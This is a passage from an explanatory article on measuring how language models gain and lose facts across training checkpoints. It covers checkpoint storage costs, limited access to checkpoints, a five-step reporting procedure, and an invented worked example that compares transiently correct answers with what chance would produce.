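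Saving many checkpoints from one training run takes far fewer resources than repeating the run. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a seven-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, so 1,000 of them need 14 terabytes. Yamaguchi and colleagues needed about 1,136 GPU hours to train one three-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, and they had enough compute to repeat only one of their 12 comparisons with other random seeds.

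Limited access to checkpoints is the other obstacle. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, even when they give researchers some access to a model's internals, and that access to more than one run of a large model is even rarer. Developers who don't want to release early weights could publish a table showing which test questions each checkpoint answered correctly. Researchers could use it to count gains, losses and temporarily correct answers, but not to test whether lost facts remain in the weights.

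### A short reporting procedure

A report on facts learned and lost could follow these steps:

1. Choose the questions, prompts, scoring rule and checkpoints in advance. Anneal every checkpoint in the same way, or state which ones are unannealed.
2. Report the final model's accuracy as its score.
3. For each earlier checkpoint, report the gains and losses relative to the final one.
4. Report the ever-correct rate and the number of checkpoints behind it.
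5. Calculate how many transiently correct answers chance would produce, and compare this with the number observed.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 four-option questions and four checkpoints.

| | 25% of training | 50% | 75% | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 55% | 62% | 67% | 70% |
| Gained by the end | 228 | 154 | 110 | – |
| Lost by the end | 78 | 74 | 80 | – |

Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly at the final checkpoint, and its ever-correct rate is 88%. The transiently correct share is then 18%, or 180 questions. That is 60% of the 300 questions the model gets wrong at the end, which sounds like a lot of forgetting.

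If the model never forgot anything and guessed whenever it didn't know an answer, it would have been guessing on those 300 questions at all three earlier checkpoints. If the guesses were independent, the chance of at least one right answer per question would be 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, so we would expect about 173 questions to have one. That number typically varies by about nine questions by chance, so the observed 180 is no evidence of forgetting.

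If the same counts came from open-ended questions on which a blind guess succeeded once in 1,000 tries, chance would produce about one transiently correct answer, so guessing could not explain the other 179. In many of those cases, the model could still be rating a right and a wrong answer almost equally and switching between them from one checkpoint to the next.

To check for this, the researchers could compare the final checkpoint with one saved only 1,000 steps earlier. If the model lost 60 answers over that interval, most of the 74 to 80 losses in the table would probably be the same rapid turnover. If it lost only five, most of the losses would have to come from slower changes, and those questions would be worth asking again in other wordings.
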